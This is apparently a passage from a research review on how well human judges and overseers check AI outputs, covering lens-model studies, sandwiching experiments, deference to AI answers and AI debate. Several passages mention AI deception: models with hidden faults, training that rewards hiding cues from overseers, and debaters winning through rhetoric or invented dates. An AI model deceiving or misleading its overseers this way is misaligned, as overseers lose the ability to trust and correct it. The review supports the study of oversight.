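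Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that experts are inept. Most of these studies concern noisy, hard-to-predict outcomes, where a formula has an advantage because it applies weak cues consistently. They know of no study in which clinicians missed a very strong cue that the formula picked up. A formula also has demanding requirements: the right variables, many similar past cases, a measurable outcome and a world that doesn't change too much. Many questions about advanced AI have no outcome that anyone can measure, so nobody can fit a formula to answer them.

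### A model of the judge

When outcomes are missing, researchers can fit the formula to the expert's judgements instead. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Each profile had 11 scores. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weights on those scores that best reproduced the clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

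Goldberg then checked both the clinicians and their models against the actual diagnoses. 86 per cent of the clinicians were less accurate than their own models. This was still true of 72 per cent when he built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest. The improvement was small, from an average correlation of 0.28 to 0.31, but it is strange because the models were crude copies of the clinicians, made without any new information about the patients.

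The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how this can happen. Psychologists who use it call anyone who makes a judgement a judge. Take a set of cases in which the judge sees certain cues and somebody later learns the outcomes. Fit one linear formula, a weighted sum of the cues, to the outcomes, and another to the judgements. Then

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

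where:

- r is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes, called the judge's validity.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the formula fitted to them. It measures how predictable the environment is from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgements and the predictions of the formula fitted to them. It measures how consistently the judge applies a single set of weights.
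- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something real that a weighted sum of these cues misses.

If G is 0.9, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.75 and C is zero, the second half of the equation is zero and the judge's validity is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.47. The formula fitted to the judge's judgements always applies its weights in the same way, so replacing the judge with the formula raises Rs to 1 and the validity to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The extra accuracy comes entirely from removing the judge's inconsistency, which includes the effects of tiredness, boredom and the previous case.

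The model also omits any insight that a weighted sum can't express. With these numbers, C would have to be about 0.33 for the judge to match the model, but in Goldberg's data it averaged 0.08. Modelling the typical clinician raised the correlation by about 0.07 by removing inconsistency and lowered it by about 0.05 by removing real insight, so the net improvement was small.

| | G | Re | Rs | C | Judge's validity | Model's validity |
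|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Typical clinician in Goldberg | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of 259 task settings in Karelaia and Hogarth | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The last row comes from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which combined 78 papers containing almost 320,000 individual judgements. The figure for the models is a calculation of what perfect consistency would achieve, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that a proper test needs new cases.

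In one apparent exception to the pattern, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time on average, and the models of the officers 72 per cent. But when Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72 per cent of the models beat the officers they were based on. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right for 80 per cent of the firms.

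### What modelling leaves in

Modelling a judge raises Rs but doesn't change G. If clinicians share a mistaken belief about what some test score means, a model built from their ratings will make the same mistake every time. Averaging has a similar limit. The average rating of all 29 clinicians had a validity of 0.35, which was higher than that of the typical clinician or the typical model but lower than the 0.46 of the best linear formula for these patients. Averaging raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72, so the clinicians must have shared most of their misweighting.

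Dawes and a colleague built formulas with random weights, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's patients, these formulas had an average correlation of 0.30 with the actual diagnoses, almost the same as the models of the clinicians, and equal weights gave 0.34. Knowing the direction of each cue was therefore nearly enough to match the models of the clinicians, whose success didn't depend on the clinicians' sense of how much each score matters.

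These results are partly encouraging about the reward models used in RLHF, which are also models of judges. A reward model trained on many raters may well be more accurate than the typical rater, for the same reason that Goldberg's models were. Reward models are much more flexible than weighted sums, so they can capture more of the raters' insight, but also more of their complicated mistakes.

A model of the raters' judgements can be less accurate than the raters themselves when they have the direction of a cue wrong. Suppose they reward a confident tone on questions where confident answers are more often false, and that this makes G equal to −0.2. With the other numbers from the worked example, the judge's validity would be −0.105 and the model's −0.14, because the model applies the same mistake more consistently. A developer who checks only whether the reward model agrees with the raters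 wouldn't notice, because that agreement doesn't measure G. Measuring G requires at least some cases where the developer knows the right answer independently of the raters.

### Does the lens model support the two conditions?

The lens model helps with the worry about circularity, because Re measures how predictable an environment is without reference to how well experts do in it. In the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, people matched and applied the right weights somewhat better where the environment was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.35. They found no such relation in the laboratory studies. Professionals in the field have usually had years to learn, while laboratory participants typically have an afternoon, so these results give Kahneman and Klein some limited support.

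Participants classed as experts were no more accurate than novices. The experts worked on less predictable tasks, but after adjusting for this, they were only more consistent, not more accurate. Saying "we used experts" is therefore weak assurance when nobody has measured their accuracy. The result doesn't show that training is useless, because hardly any studies give novices and experts the same realistic task.

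Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved with practice and when told how strongly each cue was related to the outcome, but found no evidence that telling them only the outcome of each case helped. In a noisy task, one outcome carries little information, and a learner may draw the wrong lesson from it, as the MBA students did. A developer who wants raters to improve should probably explain which features of an answer go with errors, as well as telling them which verdicts were wrong.

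### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting is a good way to compare expert judgement with machines because events show who was right. Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast public events, runs a regular contest between professional forecasters with strong records and AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

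A statistical tie doesn't prove that the two teams were equally good, and four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, according to AFP's "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026).

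This contest differs from Meehl's because the bots are built on language models and can reason about each question, whereas his formulas added up a few fixed scores. It is also a harder test for the machines, because these professionals get clear feedback and were selected for their accuracy, advantages that Meehl's clinicians mostly lacked. If people who learn under such good conditions can now only match the machines, an overseer who disagrees with an AI system's forecast shouldn't assume that the AI is wrong.

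A team that pooled the forecasts of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points a question and did much worse than the ten best bots alone. Adding judges helps only if they are reasonably good or at least make different mistakes.

### Do experts know their own reasons?

Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their verdicts, hoping to catch bad ones. This works only if people have some access to the causes of their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often lack this access. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced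 them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on a few trials they used sleight of hand to substitute the other photograph. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps, even counting suspicions they voiced afterwards. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

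Neither study involved experts or important decisions, and people may not care much which of two strangers is prettier. But their explanations for the swapped photographs sounded much like their explanations for real choices. Someone reading a rater's written rationale would have the same difficulty telling whether it describes what produced the rating.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. People can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, for example by thinking aloud as they do a sum. Their reports become unreliable when someone asks them afterwards why they did something, or asks about an influence they never attended to. The stockings study asked for that kind of report. No shopper could have observed the effect of position, which appears only when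 someone compares the choices of many shoppers.

This reply is convincing, but it applies more to deliberate reasoning than to recognition. Someone checking a proof line by line is aware of each step and can report it, whereas recognition happens too quickly and automatically for people to observe anything but the result. If most expert skill is recognition, experts will often be unable to report the most important part of it. Larrick and Feiler note that people who tried to build AI systems from experts' descriptions of their own methods found that the descriptions were often incomplete or even wrong.

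Other people can sometimes recover what the expert can't report. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers took them through particular cases in detail and identified the cues they were using. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. The blood tests showed which babies were infected, so the researchers could check what the nurses told them.

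For AI oversight, it would make sense to have raters think aloud while they check an answer, and to treat explanations they write afterwards as guesses that need testing. A simple test is to change the feature a rater cites and see whether the verdict changes.

### Checking the tasks of AI oversight

**Code with good tests.** A programmer who reviews AI-written code and then runs it comes close to meeting both conditions. Bugs usually leave visible traces, and a failed test reveals a missed one within minutes. Experience with colleagues' code may still mislead the programmer. In that code, tidy names and careful comments may go with careful logic, but an AI system can produce tidy names whether or not the logic is right. Tidiness has therefore lost some of its validity as a cue, and the programmer needs feedback on AI code to find that out. Faults that no test covers, such as a subtle security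 hole, may give no feedback for years.

Someone who checks an answer against its source, such as a summary against the original document, has excellent cues. Checkers usually get no feedback, because nobody reviews their work, but an employer could easily provide it by slipping in summaries with known errors.

**Answers outside the rater's knowledge.** The GlobalLogic rater who was given astrophysics questions couldn't use the cues that would have settled them, and the only feedback came from other raters. This feedback resembles the typhoid doctor's. Raters who learn to match one another will agree more often and so appear more reliable, without becoming more accurate.

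A reviewer who judges whether an AI system's alignment research is sound may wait years to learn whether they were right, or may never learn. Nobody knows how reliably the cues they use indicate sound research. Experienced scientists have a feel for promising work, but they developed it on human research in fields where experiments eventually exposed mistakes. That feel may carry over to alignment research done by AI to some extent, but expertise is often fractionated, meaning that experts can be skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others. This is a reason to measure how well it carries over before relying on it.

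**Spotting deception or hidden aims.** The auditors who are good with accounts but poor with fraud are a worrying comparison, since fraud is rare, takes new forms and is deliberately hidden. Researchers can give overseers practice by deliberately training models with hidden faults for them to find. Larrick and Feiler describe how flight simulators let pilots rehearse many situations without the real consequences of their mistakes, and these exercises could do the same for overseers. The main uncertainty is whether real deception would look like the planted kind. The cues overseers learn could also stop working if developers' training methods reward a system for hiding them.

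Experts would struggle to learn to predict whether a system will cause a catastrophe, mostly because they lack feedback. There may be good early signs, but nobody has seen enough of them to learn what they look like, and getting that experience would require catastrophes that nobody should want. The absence of a catastrophe would also be hard to interpret, because a dangerous system that hasn't yet had an opportunity to do harm looks the same as a safe one.

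Individual overseers don't have to learn everything from their own cases. Medical students start from what earlier doctors discovered, and Larrick and Feiler stress that a profession can accumulate knowledge that no member could have gathered alone. AI developers could pool records of failures and near misses and train overseers on them. But a profession can pass on mistakes too, as doctors did with bloodletting for centuries. Shared records would help most with kinds of failure that somebody has already detected, and much less with those that every overseer has missed.

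## How well do people check an AI's answers when the AI helps them?

An AI system may be able to supply the cues a rater lacks on an unfamiliar subject such as astrophysics. It can define terms, find evidence and set out its reasoning. But the help comes from the same kind of system the rater is checking, and a rater who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge the help either.

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether such help works. She called it sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model by any method except consulting experts or their writings, and the experts then grade the result. Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated research and nonsense.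 The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, and know that they have succeeded. Everyone may be in their position with more capable systems, but in this test an expert can tell them afterwards where they went wrong. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who can't fully specify or check the software they want.

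### An encouraging first result

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced expert graders. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in the five minutes allowed for each.

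On the exam questions, people averaged 57 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the model, while the model alone scored 66 per cent at best. On the stories, the figures were 49, 77 and 67 per cent. Participants also described sensible ways of checking, such as asking for single facts before asking about the whole question, resetting the chat to see whether the model would repeat a claim, and asking for quotations they could find in the story.

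These averages come from four people per task. Each group began with five, but the researchers dropped one from each for doing too well without help, since the design requires non-experts. They also told participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. When participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

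### Answering what you know

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they didn't consult the model. These results would be surprising if careful cross-examination had produced the gains. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

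By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole gain. With four options, someone who knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57 per cent, as the participants did on their own. The model also scored 57 per cent when asked directly. If it was equally accurate on the questions people knew and the ones they didn't, someone who answered 43 questions out of 100 and deferred on the other 57 would get about 76 right, close to the participants' average of 75 with the model's help.

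The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because hard questions lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use. The strategy also doesn't explain the results on the stories, where few participants could have known the answer and the length of the conversation made no difference. On the stories, people probably did check the model's answers against its source. But if the gain on exam questions came from what people already knew, it will shrink as models gain the same knowledge, and we can learn little from it about whether people can spot a model's mistakes.

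### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on subjects where most people know very little. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The model was GPT-3.5. (One passage in the longer version of the paper names GPT-4, but its methods section and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 both give GPT-3.5.)

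The model answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. For each question, they gave a first answer, chatted with the model using tips from the earlier study, and then answered again, which typically took about seven minutes in total. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's answers (p = 0.007 for the difference).

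Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for each of the two answers, a setup that resembles a simple form of debate. They were less swayed by the model's own answer than the other participants and did better on the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the difference was not significant.

### Why copying is hard to beat

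An overseer who accepts every answer the AI gives will be as accurate as the AI. That accuracy is the deference baseline, and checking the answers improves accuracy only if the overseer beats it. Suppose an AI gets 75 of 100 two-option questions right, and an overseer overturns 20 of its answers, 8 that were wrong and 12 that were right. The overseer ends with 71 right answers, 4 below the baseline.

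This overseer has some skill, having rejected 32 per cent of the wrong answers and only 16 per cent of the right ones. But right answers are three times as common, so the overseer still rejected more right answers than wrong ones. The overseer would have to be three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one just to reject equal numbers of each. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the overseer would have to be 19 times as likely.

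The participants in the experiment were in much the same position. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Their overall score implies that they answered incorrectly in about 103 of the 576 cases where the model was right. They therefore gave a different answer from the model's about 38 per cent of the time when it was wrong and about 18 per cent of the time when it was right.

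Some of those 72 successes came from good checking. In 40 of them, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several exchanges. In another 20, the model supported the right answer after being wrong when the researchers first asked. A more consistent model would give people fewer chances to succeed in either way.

Oversight should be judged on more than accuracy. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer catches no mistakes, and developers learn nothing from their verdicts that they couldn't learn from the answers themselves. If missing a dangerous answer is much worse than rejecting a sound one, catching 8 mistakes could be worth 12 false alarms, particularly if the overseer can send doubtful answers to an expert instead of overturning them. But when developers use the verdicts directly as training labels, each false alarm trains the model to treat a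 sound answer as wrong.

### When research makes people surer of a mistake

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on much the same subjects over several weeks. This time the AI was GPT-4, which was again right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants estimated how likely each option was to be right, read the AI's answer and explanation, and gave new estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave final estimates.

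One group also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", it suggested looking up the two words that differed between the options. This group scored 73 per cent and the other 74 per cent, which was not a significant difference. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

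Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 per cent, beating all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's score. But their scores varied much more than those of people who saw the answers, as we would expect if seeing them moved both strong and weak researchers' scores closer to the AI's own 75 per cent.

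Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. (The paper shows this rise in a chart but doesn't give a number.) One participant who grew more confident in a wrong answer wrote that nothing they found had specifically disputed it: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, could explain why people accepted the AI's answer to begin with. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people both to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes measuring it by counting how often wrong advice overturns a judgement that was right at first. Confirmation bias, the more general tendency to favour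 information that supports what one already believes, could explain why research then strengthened people's belief in the answer.

People can reasonably become more confident in an answer when they search for problems with it and find none. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up a problem with 40 per cent of wrong answers and, misleadingly, with 10 per cent of right ones. Someone who starts 75 per cent confident in each answer should rise to about 82 per cent after finding no problem and fall to about 43 per cent after finding one. Their average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66 per cent. If it rises instead, they are probably overlooking contrary evidence, or counting a search that was unlikely to expose the mistake as support for the answer.

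Recchia and colleagues point out that the same bias could affect judgements of alignment before anyone uses an oversight method. An evaluator deciding whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is true may already expect the answer to be yes, because the model is right about so much else and the evaluator's institution wants the claim to be true.

### People and AI in other fields

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

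The second average combines two opposite results. People working with the AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments found both results using the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. At identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, that is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI is better.

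Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* to cover generative AI, drawing on 420 papers, and found much the same. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only a little of this work, so the update may contain mistakes. But its results agree with those of the earlier analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies. Results varied a lot between experiments, and people and AI together tended to do better when they handled separate parts of a task.

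### Help that leaves out the verdict

Recent experiments on oversight tasks show how help from an AI can backfire. Shi and colleagues asked questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Panels of three raters scored 62.5 per cent without help, and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3 per cent. The raters were right and the model wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have scored 78 per cent.

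In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, in random order. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but their accuracy on questions the model got wrong by itself fell from 37 to 21 per cent. They also recognised 81 per cent of the unsafe plans instead of 90. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused the difference. However, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had found something similar with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On the questions where the model had the lowest confidence, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28 to 38 per cent, about what the model scored alone. The improvement came mostly from adopting correct suggestions rather than catching errors.

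The best evidence that people can improve on an AI's accuracy comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Raters checked the accuracy of individual sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 88 per cent of the time and individual raters 75 per cent. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and used the raters' majority verdict for the 280 of 1,918 sentences where it was low. On those 280 sentences the raters were right 71 per cent of the time and the AI 61 per cent, so the combination reached 89 per cent overall. When raters also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91 per cent. Showing them the reasoning and verdict as well made them less accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

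A well-designed procedure can do better than deferring to the AI, but this one works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points from a similar method, because their model was often as confident when wrong as when right. The best form of help may also change with practice. In a later round, Jain and colleagues found that raters working alone had improved to 83 per cent. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full display, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made them worse.

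### Would experts with more time do better?

Most of these participants were paid online workers spending a few minutes on questions outside their field. Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested. They used models from 2023. A current model can find better evidence for an overseer, but it also makes fewer mistakes, so the overseer has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones to improve on it. People might check answers better on longer tasks, since an engineer with a week to check a program can run and test it.

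An AI's wrong answers can mislead experts as well as novices. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut correct ratings from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers, and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

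*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists resisted wrong AI answers much better than the radiologists did. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting its answer did harm in 12 of those, or one in ten. Such harm occurred in only 0.2 per cent of all observations, largely because the AI was rarely wrong. The pathologists may have done better than the radiologists partly because nobody had planted the errors to mislead them.

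*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials in which doctors used AI to diagnose or manage cases. Doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources in two of the trials, but they did not clearly outperform the AI working alone in any of them.

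## Does watching two AIs debate correct human error?

People who check an AI's answers with that AI's help tend to miss the mistakes it doesn't point out. Debate adds a second AI to point them out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). The two AIs argue for opposing answers in short, alternating statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Because only one can win, training them to win should teach each to expose the other's errors.

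Suppose the two AIs disagree about the total of a 1,024-page account book, which the judge has no time to add up. The debater with the right total asks its opponent for the subtotals of the two halves. These must add up to the opponent's wrong total, so at least one of them is wrong. The honest debater picks a half with a wrong subtotal and asks for the subtotals of its two halves. After ten rounds the dispute has narrowed to a single page, which the judge can check in a minute.

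Irving and colleagues made the point more generally with complexity theory, which classifies computing problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. A judge who can do only a modest amount of checking, and who reads one AI's case for its answer, can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most specialists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. But the result assumes that the judge never gets the last small step wrong.

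Debate with human judges depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. The honest debater must find a flaw in the lie, and the judge must see that the flaw is serious even when the other side plays it down. Both are easy when the debate is about an account book, because each page has one right total. But if the question is whether a drug trial was well designed, a weak reply to a good objection might sound as convincing as the objection. Experiments with human judges mainly test whether people can tell a good objection from a weak reply.

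### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In two early experiments, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading short arguments for competing answers didn't make people more accurate at answering hard questions about long stories, whether each side had one turn or two.

Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023. People wrote the debates, and the judge couldn't read the passage being debated. The judge had to rely on the debaters' arguments and the excerpts they chose to reveal, according to *Arguing for the Truth*, a later report on AI debaters. Michael and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancy. The researchers thought more careful judges would have avoided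 many of the errors in debate, but not those in consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) then used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time.

These experiments suited debate because an honest debater could often settle a dispute by quoting the decisive sentence, and the judge could trust that the quotation was real. Many questions about advanced AI have no such text to quote. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on questions where the debaters had no more information than the judges, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer alone.

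### Judges who already hold a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people have strong opinions. Judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs assessed factual claims with help from two AI advisers on opposite sides (debate) or from only one (consultancy). Debate did better than consultancy by 4 to 10 per cent across the two subjects. On the COVID-19 claims, its advantage was 15.2 per cent for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 per cent for sceptics, but the sceptics' gain was not statistically significant.

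These gains are measured against consultancy, where people with mainstream beliefs seem to have done rather badly. They were somewhat less accurate than the sceptics with one adviser and about equally accurate with two, so the gains don't necessarily show that debate mostly helps people who are already right. A lone adviser who argues for a falsehood can talk people out of a true belief, and an opponent makes that harder. The evidence that the two groups benefited differently is also fairly weak (p = 0.13).

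Experimenters can tell whether debate improves people's beliefs only if they record those beliefs beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did so in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person considered one of ten scientific or technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror-image molecules, chose between a true and a false statement about a detail of it, and rated their confidence. They then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words a turn, and chose again. In another condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the statements and the person could question it. The experimenters roughly balanced the numbers of people who began with a true belief about the general topic and people who began with a false one, for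 example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). Nineteen of them switched to the true statement and four switched to the false one. In consultancy, where people heard from a single adviser, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so accuracy fell slightly. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

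### Does the low starting point explain the gain?

A starting accuracy of 41.3 per cent is worse than guessing. A group that starts below 50 per cent will improve on average even if people switch answers at random, because more of them start with the wrong answer. A quarter of the 92 people changed their minds. Random switching would have produced an expected net gain of four correct answers, but the actual gain was 15, so the low start explains only part of the improvement.

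Two other groups in the same study are a useful check because they also judged a debate alone before discussing it. They started close to 50 per cent.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to true | Switched to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
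| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

Neither of these groups improved significantly by itself after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Together, though, the three debate groups went from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, with 58 people switching to the true statement and 25 to the false one. This gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate of debate's effect here than the headline 16 points.

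The comparison with consultancy is less reliable. A rough test of the final scores, 57.6 against 48.8 per cent, gives a p-value of about 0.25. Comparing the improvements instead gives about 0.03, but that result depends on the debate group having started low.

People who began with a false belief about the general topic improved most, from 20 to 44 per cent, while those with a true belief rose from 62 to 70. This looks like the opposite of the COVID-19 result, in which sceptics gained least. But people who start with more wrong answers have more room to improve, and the two studies measure gains against different baselines. The strength of the beliefs may also matter. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that most people know little about, and someone who wrongly thinks that quantum computers don't exist yet will probably give it up more readily than someone with firm views on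 vaccines.

After the debate, most people in that group still chose the false statement. Another 89 people afterwards answered a question about a different detail of the same topic, to test whether the correction extended to that detail. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about the same as people who answered the original question, but the confidence interval of 49 to 67 per cent includes chance.

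The choice of topics may have made the truth easier to spot. In the examples given for all ten topics, the true general position is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress on it, and the false one is that they haven't or can't. An honest debater can cite names and dates for real achievements. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, one AI pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other could only insist that the technology had never really worked and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who simply favoured the side with more specific facts would do well on such questions. This heuristic is sensible when debaters stick to real facts, but an AI can invent a date as easily as recall one, and the experimenters had told participants not to look anything up.

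The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them. At least one is debatable because it implies that 3D printing has already made it possible to fabricate human organs.

### Rhetoric in a detective story

Judges may also respond to features of an argument that are unrelated to its truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the facts, made its case and replied to the other. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the story, and could earn a small bonus by picking the side that accused the culprit.

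In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical technique in its argument and its rebuttal. Some debaters kept returning to their opening facts to frame everything else, which the researchers call anchoring. Others argued at greater length, used technical or legal jargon, or committed a fallacy such as a false choice between two options. The side accusing the real culprit used the technique in half of these debates and the other side used it in the rest, which let the researchers separate the technique's effect from the effect of being right.

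When the first speaker used a rhetorical technique, 66.9 per cent of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7 per cent when the second speaker used one. Liu and colleagues report half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points, as the average shift towards the side using rhetoric (p = 0.002). Judges therefore chose that side about 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the techniques had no effect. Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was significant alone, since each was based on about 75 people, so the study can't show which techniques swayed judges.

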